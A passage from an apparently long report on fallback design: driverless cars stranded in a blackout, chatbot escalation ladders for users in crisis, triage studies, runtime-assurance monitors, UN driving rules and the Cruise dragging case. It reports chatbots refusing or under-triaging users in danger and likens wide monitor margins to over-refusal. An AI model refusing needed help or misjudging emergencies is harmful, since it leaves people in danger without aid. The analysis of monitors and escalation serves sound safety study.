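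The default also has to work without a connection. Smith points out that if the power cut had brought down all wireless communications, the vehicles could not have received any help. SAE J3016, an industry standard on driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle reaches when it can't continue. By the time of the blackout, Smith had been pushing for four years to add a minimum standard to that condition. He noted with regret that the term might soon change to "mitigated risk condition". He sees the vehicles that stopped in live traffic lanes as proof that a minimum is needed.

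### A way for outsiders to give orders

The ambulance crew knew the vehicle had to move but had no quick way to move it. Firefighters in San Francisco first try hand signals, then the vehicle's external speaker or microphone. If the company can't move the vehicle remotely, it may give them control. Each attempt takes time away from the emergency, so the crew should be able to skip to whichever method works.

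A hotline to human operators needs its own staff, because one that shares operators with the fleet will slow down whenever the fleet has a problem. It also needs a physical backup for when the phone link fails. Waymo's robotaxis have a manual override that lets someone move them, but the Assembly committee notes that Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel that could serve as one.

If anyone could give orders through the channel, an impostor could use it to clear a street or trap a passenger. Companies therefore need to verify officials before an emergency. California's law allows time for this by giving companies 30 business days to set up geofencing for an official who requests it. A paramedic standing in front of a vehicle can't wait that long, so the operator who answers has to be able to act on what the vehicle's cameras show.

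## Chatbots and people in danger

A chatbot usually has nobody standing by when a user is suicidal, injured or threatening someone, whereas a driverless taxi can ask a remote assistant for help. The chatbot can do little more than reply. The company that runs it can take further steps, such as alerting a relative or the police, and it has to decide how sure it must be before taking each one.

### Why a bare refusal can do harm

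A chatbot should not give a suicide method to someone who asks for one, but a bare refusal may cut off the only conversation that person is having about suicide. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, move to a safer reply and show local crisis resources, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). This is a form of safe completion.

If someone describes the signs of a diabetic emergency and the chatbot replies that it can't give medical advice, they may go to bed and wait for the morning. If a chatbot can't tell how serious an injury or illness is, it should say that it can't rule out an emergency and tell the person to call an ambulance now.

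When a user threatens someone else, the person at risk isn't in the conversation and can't ask for help. Refusing to assist with an attack protects that person only if the user needed the assistance.

### The ladder of responses

| Response | Who has to act next | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking safely | Nobody | An awkward reply |
| Give a helpline or emergency number | The user | A moment's annoyance |
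| Connect the user to a person, such as a crisis counsellor | The counsellor | Time that another caller needed |
| Alert a parent or a contact the user has chosen | The contact | Embarrassment, and perhaps a damaged relationship |
| Tell the authorities | The police | A police visit or an arrest |

A company doesn't have to try these in order. If a user writes that they are outside an ex-partner's house with a gun, the company is justified in going straight to the police.

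ChatGPT takes the first two steps for all users. It encourages distressed users to turn to professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. For the third step, it shows contact details for services such as 988, the US crisis line, but users have to get in touch themselves.

In May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a ChatGPT feature that can alert a contact chosen by an adult user. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a link to guidance, but no extracts from the chat. The feature doesn't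 help users who haven't set it up, including those with nobody to nominate, who may need it most.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* reports that Meta has announced alerts for parents whose children discuss self-harm with its chatbot. Anthropic instead requires users to enter a birth date showing that they are over 18, which does little to protect a teenager who enters a false one.

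Notifying the police is the last step and involves the most review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag a conversation, trained reviewers who read it in context, and a deeper investigation for a small number of cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, is broader. It allows disclosure that the company believes in good faith is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

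In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Ending the chat stops the model from feeding the fixation, but the model also loses the chance to calm the person, who can carry on with another chatbot that may have weaker monitoring.

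### Why a chatbot can't call an ambulance

General chatbots such as ChatGPT can't call or text 911, the US emergency number, or silently notify a local dispatch centre. A former dispatcher writing for Police1, a news site for police officers, explains why this would be difficult to add. A chat service often has no reliable address for the user, and a guess based on an internet connection may point to the wrong town. The call also has to reach the right local centre, which needs a number to call back. If the software mistook song lyrics for a suicide note, it could send police to the home of someone in no danger. People could also trigger these visits on purpose to harass others.

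The dispatcher proposes four alternatives:

- Users could enrol in a "safety profile" with a verified phone number, address and emergency contacts, which the chatbot would share with their permission.
- The chatbot could connect the user to a crisis counsellor, who would decide whether to call 911.
- Dispatch centres could accept alerts from chatbots as data in a standard format, separately from calls, and decide for themselves what to do with them.
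- The chatbot could show a button that dials 911, help the user confirm their address, and stay on the screen during the call.

The button is the easiest to build, because the call comes from the user's own phone. But it can't help someone who has lost consciousness or doesn't want to be saved. Sending the case to a counsellor first adds a delay, but it lets a trained person assess an uncertain detection before armed responders are sent.

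### How well chatbots recognise emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, giving 960 replies. Three physicians independently set each case's correct level of urgency. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the tool did well on the two middle levels. However, it rated 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent and 52% of emergencies as not urgent enough. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

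The tool's crisis messages were also erratic. In cases involving suicidal thoughts, the messages appeared more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient described one, although a specific method usually signals greater danger.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's design inflated the failures. The tool had to choose one of four letters and give a numerical confidence score, and it could not ask clarifying questions. The critique also found that, in open-weight models, internal features related to medicine were active while a model read the case but inactive when it chose the letter. The letter may therefore be a poor guide to what the model would have advised in ordinary prose. The original researchers considered their test lenient because real patients leave things out, but the critique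 responds that real patients can also answer questions.

This is a good reason not to treat 52% as the failure rate in everyday use. But letting a chatbot ask questions helps only if it asks the right ones, and a frightened user may leave after the first reply.

Newer models still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 replies from each, 50 of them to high-risk cases:

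| Model | High-risk cases rated too low | High-risk cases with every warning sign recognised | All cases rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 8 of 150 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 10 of 150 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 11 of 150 |

These error rates are far lower than those for ChatGPT Health, but the cases and format were different, so the gap doesn't measure progress. With only 50 high-risk replies, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of missed emergencies could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

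*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) put all the necessary facts into a single message and asked each chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated an emergency too low 23 times, and reported high confidence each time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all replies that included a rating. A deployer that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of the 23.

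A chatbot that recognises danger must also send a warning in time. In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, a version that OpenAI launched in August. The testers used more than a dozen accounts and over 4,000 prompts. No parent received an alert within an hour, even when the prompts explicitly described a crisis, and referrals to hotlines fell after the teen version launched (Mint, *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?*). OpenAI objected that linking a parent's account can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alerts (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who sets up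 the controls during a crisis could have no working alerts for hours.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The first victims were Van Rootselaar's mother and younger brother, followed by five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Van Rootselaar then died by suicide. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

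O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it because they found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

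The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. For the user, a ban is a refusal that withdraws the service without bringing anyone to help them or protect potential victims.

The letter set out several changes:

- OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria.
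- Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.
- It also promised to review periodically the thresholds that its automated systems use.

OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with experts "several months" before the letter. If the new criteria were in place before the attack, rechecking old bans against them might have identified the account. A company that loosens its criteria should therefore also apply the new ones to past cases, starting with the most serious. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, because that depends on what the police would have done.

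British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The province's attorney general said at the time that the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

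On 3 December, a federal judge ordered the release of the chats, with narrow redactions of material such as tactical advice on weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the judge as calling ChatGPT's replies to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue". The lawsuits therefore concern both the first and last steps on the ladder.

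### Legal duties

Two US state laws passed in 2025 require companies to respond to suicidal users. California's SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. New York's law covers similar "AI companions". Whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT fits these definitions depends on how courts read them.

| | California, SB 243 | New York |
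|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Trigger | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The operator detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Required response | A notice referring the user to a crisis service | A notice referring the user to a crisis service |
| Standing duties | Keep and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and report the number of referrals each year from July 2027 | Keep a protocol with reasonable efforts to detect and address such statements |
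| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The state attorney general can seek penalties |

Both laws stop at the second step and don't require a company to alert a relative or the police. Their crisis duties cover suicide and self-harm, not threats to others. A company could comply with both laws without telling anyone about a threat like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely partly on an older California duty, which requires a psychotherapist to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient has seriously threatened. In November 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing that the duty doesn't apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the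 school.

A therapist knows the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users whom it has never met. This difference matters less once a trained employee has read a particular conversation and judged the threat credible, as the plaintiffs say happened. If courts impose a duty only at that point, companies might review fewer conversations, so a law would also have to require them to make a reasonable effort to look for threats.

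### False alarms and privacy

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is in imminent danger, and that a detector has 99% sensitivity (it flags 99% of those in danger) and 99% specificity (it correctly passes over 99% of the rest). Among a million users:

1. 100 are in danger, and the detector flags 99 of them.
2. 999,900 are not in danger, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999.
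3. Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 are true, which is about 1 in 100.

Human review can greatly increase the share of alerts that are true. If reviewers confirm 95% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 94 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are true. If they confirm 5% of the false alerts, only about 16% of the remaining alerts are true. The higher error rate may be more realistic, because the false alerts come from conversations that a good detector has already misclassified.

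Reviewing alerts also takes a large staff. With 100 million users, the same detector would produce about a million alerts. If that happened every week and each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 4,200 full-time reviewers.

How sure the company needs to be depends on the step, and Chow's comparison of expected costs applies here too. If a step prevents harm B when the danger is real and does harm F when the alarm is false, it is worth taking when the probability of real danger is above F/(F + B). With invented values:

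| Step | B | F | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Alert a chosen contact | 200 | 20 | 9% |
| Tell the police | 800 | 400 | 33% |

Given these values, the detector's 1% is enough to show a helpline automatically, but the company needs human review before it contacts anyone else. With the weaker reviewers, at 16%, the company could alert a chosen contact but should not call the police without more evidence. The values will vary by place because police visits are more dangerous in some places than in others.

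Referrals have had mixed results. OpenAI reported a Florida user who wrote in ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend, and he pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill. Anthropic told police about a user who had threatened its chief executive and claimed to have bought a rifle, but the user was not arrested or charged. In September 2026, another report from Anthropic led to the arrest of a Florida woman who described her Claude conversation as a diary.

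A Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI referred conversations to law enforcement in which he had allegedly discussed killing his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received only the farmer's messages (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A referral should include the chatbot's replies, because without them an officer can't tell whether the user raised a subject or was answering the model.

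Privacy matters for safety as well as for its own sake. People tell chatbots things they haven't told anyone else, and some will stop if they expect a police visit. A company that reports too readily could get fewer warnings and fewer chances to suggest a helpline. The argument for privacy is strongest for suicidal adults, who can choose a contact in advance and mainly endanger themselves. It is weaker for threats against others, because the potential victim never agreed to bear the risk.

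Outsiders can't yet judge whether companies have struck the right balance. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to charges, how many concerned specific people or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that regulation should begin by making companies publish their standards for escalation and yearly totals of their reports to the authorities. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures. Totals alone would not be enough, because a company could make 200 referrals by selecting cases carefully or by missing many threats. A useful report would also give the number of conversations that staff reviewed, the outcome of each referral where the police share it, and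 the number of known attackers whose accounts the company had seen but not reported.

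## Fallback in vehicles, aircraft, robots and medical devices

A chatbot takes no further action once it stops replying, whatever happens to the user. But a car keeps rolling after its software fails, an aircraft keeps flying until it lands or crashes, and a person with diabetes still needs insulin when their pump stops. Before choosing a fallback for such a machine, the designer has to determine whether a safe state exists, whether the machine can reach it unaided, and how long it can stay there.

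| Machine | Safe state | Can it get there unaided? | How long can it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy machine | Beam off | Yes, losing power is enough | Until the patient needs the next session |
| Car on a motorway | Stopped clear of traffic | Only if it can still sense the road and steer | Minutes or hours, depending on the place |
| Aircraft | Stopped on the ground | Only with working controls and a runway within range | Indefinitely, but fuel limits the time to get there |
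| Two-legged robot | Sitting or lying down | Only while its motors have power | Until someone collects it |
| Insulin pump | Delivering a preset dose | Yes, if the pump itself works | Hours or days, if the user checks their blood sugar |

The appropriate fallback also depends on what has failed. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might stop immediately, because moving any further is a risk.

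The comparison of risks that decides when to hand over can also decide where to stop. Suppose a car stopped in a live motorway lane has a 20 in a million chance of a serious crash each minute, and a car stopped on the shoulder has a 2 in a million chance. Driving to the shoulder takes one minute and carries a risk of 60 in a million with a minor fault, or 1,000 in a million with a broken forward lidar.

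| Invented case | Risk if it stops in lane | Risk if it drives to the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Minor fault, help arrives in 30 minutes | 600 | 120 |
| Broken forward lidar, help arrives in 30 minutes | 600 | 1,060 |
| Minor fault, help arrives in 2 minutes | 40 | 64 |

The last row shows why it matters how long a stopped vehicle stays where it is. A company that can reach its vehicles quickly may be right to stop them sooner, but one with slow recovery crews needs vehicles that can get off the road.

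### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance avoids the difficulty of verifying a learned controller by leaving it unverified and surrounding it with a small system that engineers can verify. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It works as follows:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions.
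2. A monitor measures the machine's state many times a second and compares it with a boundary. Engineers have proved that the backup controller can keep the machine safe from any state inside the boundary.
3. If the machine could cross the boundary before the backup has time to act, a switch gives the backup control.
4. The backup moves the machine well inside the boundary, and only then does the switch return control.

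Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The proof covers the monitor, the switch and the backup, and does not depend on the quality of the complex controller. A developer can therefore retrain the complex controller without repeating the proof, as long as the machine's physical limits stay the same.

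A hypothetical fixed-wing drone stalls below 12 metres per second (m/s) in level flight, meaning that its wings no longer produce enough lift. Its monitor must switch from the complex controller to the backup before the drone slows to that speed. The airspeed sensor may read 1 m/s too high, and the complex controller can slow the drone by up to 3 m/s every second. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the backup takes 0.5 seconds to have an effect, so the drone could lose another 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 m/s. The monitor must therefore switch when the measured airspeed falls to 12 + 1 + 1.8 = 14.8 m/s.

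In a level turn, the wings have to produce more lift, and the stall speed rises to 12/√cos θ, where θ is the bank angle. The boundary is therefore a curve:

| Bank angle | Stall speed | Switch acts at |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 12.0 m/s | 14.8 m/s |
| 45° | 14.3 m/s | 17.1 m/s |
| 60° | 17.0 m/s | 19.8 m/s |

The backup levels the wings, adds power and lowers the nose. Lowering the nose makes the drone descend, so if a recovery can lose 20 metres of height, the monitor also has to keep the drone more than 20 metres above the ground. The rule for returning control needs a margin too. If the switch returned control at 14.8 m/s, the complex controller could immediately slow the drone again, and the two controllers might alternate several times a second. Requiring level flight at 18 m/s for five seconds would prevent this.

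The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Ice on the wings raises the stall speed, and a strong gust can cut airspeed by more than 3 m/s per second. If the monitor and the complex controller share one airspeed sensor, a blockage gives both a wrong reading. Designers can widen the margins, but then the backup interrupts good flying more often, which is the physical counterpart of over-refusal. Under the rule above, a drone could never photograph a fire at 14 m/s, even if the job required that speed.

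The US Air Force's F-16 fighters use a similar design to protect human pilots, who sometimes black out in hard turns. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts at the last moment because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch it off if it intervened earlier.

The governing document on runtime assurance for aircraft in general is F3269, a voluntary standard that ASTM International published in 2017 and revised in 2021. A manufacturer can use it to support its case for certification.

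### Why text has no stall speed

A drone's monitor tracks a few numbers, and physics limits how far they can change in a tenth of a second. Text has no such limit, and adding "not" to an evacuation instruction can reverse its meaning. The harm in a reply also depends on who is reading it and why, which a monitor can't determine from the words.

Developers therefore rely on classifiers, which may catch many harmful replies but have the same kinds of weakness as the models they check. Nobody can prove where the classifiers' errors lie. Replacing a harmful reply with a stock refusal may also leave someone in danger without help, whereas a drone's backup controller reaches a state that engineers have shown to be safe.

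Runtime assurance can still catch errors in the parts of a reply that ordinary software can check. A short program can reject a drug dose above a fixed maximum. If a fire chatbot recommends a road, a program can also check the sheriff's list of closures and block the reply if the road is on it. That check would not detect that the chatbot had misunderstood which canyon the resident was in.

### The UN rules for automated driving

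On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two sets of requirements for automated driving systems, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept vehicles approved in another member country. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the agreement's 62 parties took part in the vote and all backed the rules. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add Global Technical Regulation No. 26 to a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require members to accept each other's approvals.

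Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July calls it a draft that will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. It was therefore unlikely to take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* implied July 2026. The Global Technical Regulation needs action by each country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own rules, and must give its reasons in writing if it can't.

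The fallback duties depend on whether the system relies on a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over the driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, sets out the difference:

| | With a fallback user (ADSF-1) | Without a fallback user (ADSF-2) |
|---|---|---|
| When the system can't continue | It asks the user to take over | It brings the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition |
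| Before it transfers control | It must verify that the user is ready | No transfer is necessary |
| If the user is absent or doesn't respond | It brings the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition | Does not apply |

The UN rules use "mitigated risk condition" for what older texts call a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for the official guidance, describes a vehicle in this condition as completely stopped with its parking brake applied, perhaps with its hazard lights on. The vehicle might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where it should do so.

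This freedom fits the rules' general approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring on the road and safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Two manufacturers could therefore justify different stopping places for the same fault.

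Handing over to a fallback user is difficult because the user may be watching a film. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane-keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins stopping by itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

The new draft required the system to keep checking that the fallback user was awake and correctly seated, although a person can be both and still not know what is happening on the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the principle but complained that the draft defined neither term clearly. It also noted that poor light and eyewear can interfere with the cameras.

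Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed tighter handover rules in autumn 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the drafters' papers, lists the main changes:

- If there is too little time for a safe handover, the vehicle would go straight to a mitigated risk condition.
- The system would keep the vehicle under safe control throughout the handover, and reduce its own control gradually as the user took over.
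- Warnings would become stronger or more frequent if the user was slow to respond.
- If the user was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the system would cancel the handover, normally bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, and tell the user why.

The first change matters most for sudden faults, because without it a system might technically hand over control to a person who has two seconds to understand the scene.

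The European Union already has a stricter rule for a much easier case, cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since March 2026, these cars must go directly to a mitigated risk condition if they recognise misuse or damage. A brief error in a car's estimate of its position doesn't count as leaving its permitted area, so the car can carry on once its position is confirmed. A simple duty to stop works in a car park because a stationary car there rarely endangers anyone.

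### When a vehicle stops in an unsafe place

A vehicle can reach its mitigated risk condition just beyond a blind bend. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper submitted to the drafters in April, points out that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place or require a report when a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition in one. The regulation also doesn't require a report under the same heading when a vehicle comes into conflict with other traffic but still completes the fallback.

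In July, the drafters agreed on guidance that says failures include cases where a vehicle does not move to a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. They removed text about the chosen stopping place and postponed deciding what to do if that place contributes to a collision before the vehicle moves away. A stop beyond the blind bend could therefore count as a success if it followed the safety case.

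A strict duty to stop somewhere safe would put a manufacturer in breach whenever a car lost its steering, because such a car can only brake. It might also encourage manufacturers to keep faulty vehicles moving in search of a better place to stop. But without records of where vehicles stop, regulators can't tell whether a manufacturer's plan works. A better rule would require manufacturers to report the place and duration of every fallback stop in a live lane, without treating each one as a violation. Both details mattered when robotaxis were stranded during San Francisco's blackout.

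The drafters also disagreed about vehicles with nobody ready to drive. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to an explanation suggesting that these vehicles could meet a lower standard than vehicles with someone ready to drive. SAE wanted both kinds to aim for a safe and lawful stopping place after leaving their operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the experts dropped a related explanation because they had not fully explored how the two kinds of fallback differ.

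Several of these questions remain open. Canada has proposed requiring a system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it, which would make choosing where to stop part of the duty. The United Kingdom has asked how to assess the risk of the stop and what obligations apply afterwards. It has also suggested considering requirements for when a vehicle does not get expected remote support. A new drafting group will hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its proposals are due by January 2029.

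### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Driving on to find a better stopping place can be worse than staying put. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, but hit her and ran over her before stopping.

The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its programmed fallback for a side impact was to pull over out of traffic, which is sensible after a scrape with another car. The taxi drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching nearly 8 miles per hour, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

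Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the woman's legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track her as a pedestrian. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would very likely have stopped to look.

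In this case the pullover worked as designed, but the software was wrong about where the woman was, and the fallback depended on that information. A backup controller can't protect a machine from a state that its monitor has misidentified. After an impact, a vehicle should therefore move only if it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or beside it. Failing to detect a person is weak evidence of that if the sensors have just lost track of one.

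Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed their software so that the cars would stay still after more kinds of collision. Cruise estimated that, before the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet might drive for years without such a collision, so testers have to stage one with a dummy under the car.

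The January 2026 UN draft that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation reviewed addresses the same danger. Its requirements after a collision include "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer or firefighter. The Alliance objected that this seems to assume help will be nearby, which is not true in many parts of the United States. A car that stays still on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a dark highway could cause a second crash. But an exception for such places should have its own strict trigger, because a general permission to move would bring back the problem that hurt the woman in San Francisco.

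Cruise also left the dragging out of its first report to the US regulator. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The injury alone would have made the collision reportable, but a report that covers only the first impact can hide the harm done by the fallback. Investigators needed to know about the pullover to find the fault.

### Aircraft

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop, so its essential systems have to be fail-operational. The crew is the traditional fallback for the autopilot, but crews can fail too. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at night without reliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228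 people on board.

Disconnecting was reasonable, since the autopilot couldn't fly safely on false airspeed readings. But it returned control at the hardest moment, to pilots who had been supervising and had little time to work out what was wrong. A fallback user in a car faces the same difficulty with much less training.

Automatic emergency landing works in the opposite direction, with the machine taking over from a pilot who can't fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration first certified Garmin's Autoland in 2020, for a small Piper aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. The system chooses an airport based on runways, weather, terrain and remaining fuel. It announces its plans to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take back control at any time.

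Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland started automatically because of the low cabin pressure and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

The system radioed that the pilot was incapacitated, but the aircraft's operator later said that both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave Autoland on while they monitored it, ready to take over. The landing shows that the system can complete a real emergency flight in busy airspace, but not how it performs when only frightened passengers are aboard. The false message did little harm here, since controllers would have cleared the way in either case. In other emergencies, controllers might need to know that they could still talk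 to a pilot.

No separate UN-style regulation covers these systems. In the United States, Autoland must meet the ordinary airworthiness rules for small aircraft, which require more serious failures to be less likely. Autoland also depends on the aircraft being largely intact. If an engine fails or the controls jam, the aircraft may be unable to reach a safe state even if the software works correctly.

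### Legged robots

Cutting the power is the usual way to make an industrial machine safe. A robot arm has brakes that engage when the current stops, so it holds its position. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto people or objects nearby.

If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its top hits the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and L is the robot's height. That is about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. A real robot's knees may buckle, which would change the speed, but a machine that weighs as much as an adult could still badly hurt a person beside it.

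Machinery standards divide stops into three categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. A legged robot can use a category 1 stop to sit or kneel before its motors switch off, but a robot that has trapped someone's hand keeps moving while it does so. Operators of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot can either cut motor power immediately or let the robot settle first.

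Whether a legged robot should sit down or cut power immediately depends on what has gone wrong. If it has only lost its radio link, it should sit down. If a faulty controller is making it thrash its legs, cutting power may do less harm, even though the robot will fall. Neither is safe on a staircase, so the operational design domain might have to exclude stairs whenever people are below.

The sitting manoeuvre needs its own power and a simple controller, as in the Simplex design. The monitor has to trigger it while the battery can still supply the motors and before the robot leans too far to recover. This boundary is harder to calculate for a walking robot than an aircraft's stall speed, because it changes with every step and with any load the robot carries.

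In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. ISO standards typically take about three years to develop, so buyers in 2026 can't assume that one of these robots is safe to stand beside just because its emergency stop meets existing standards.

### Insulin pumps

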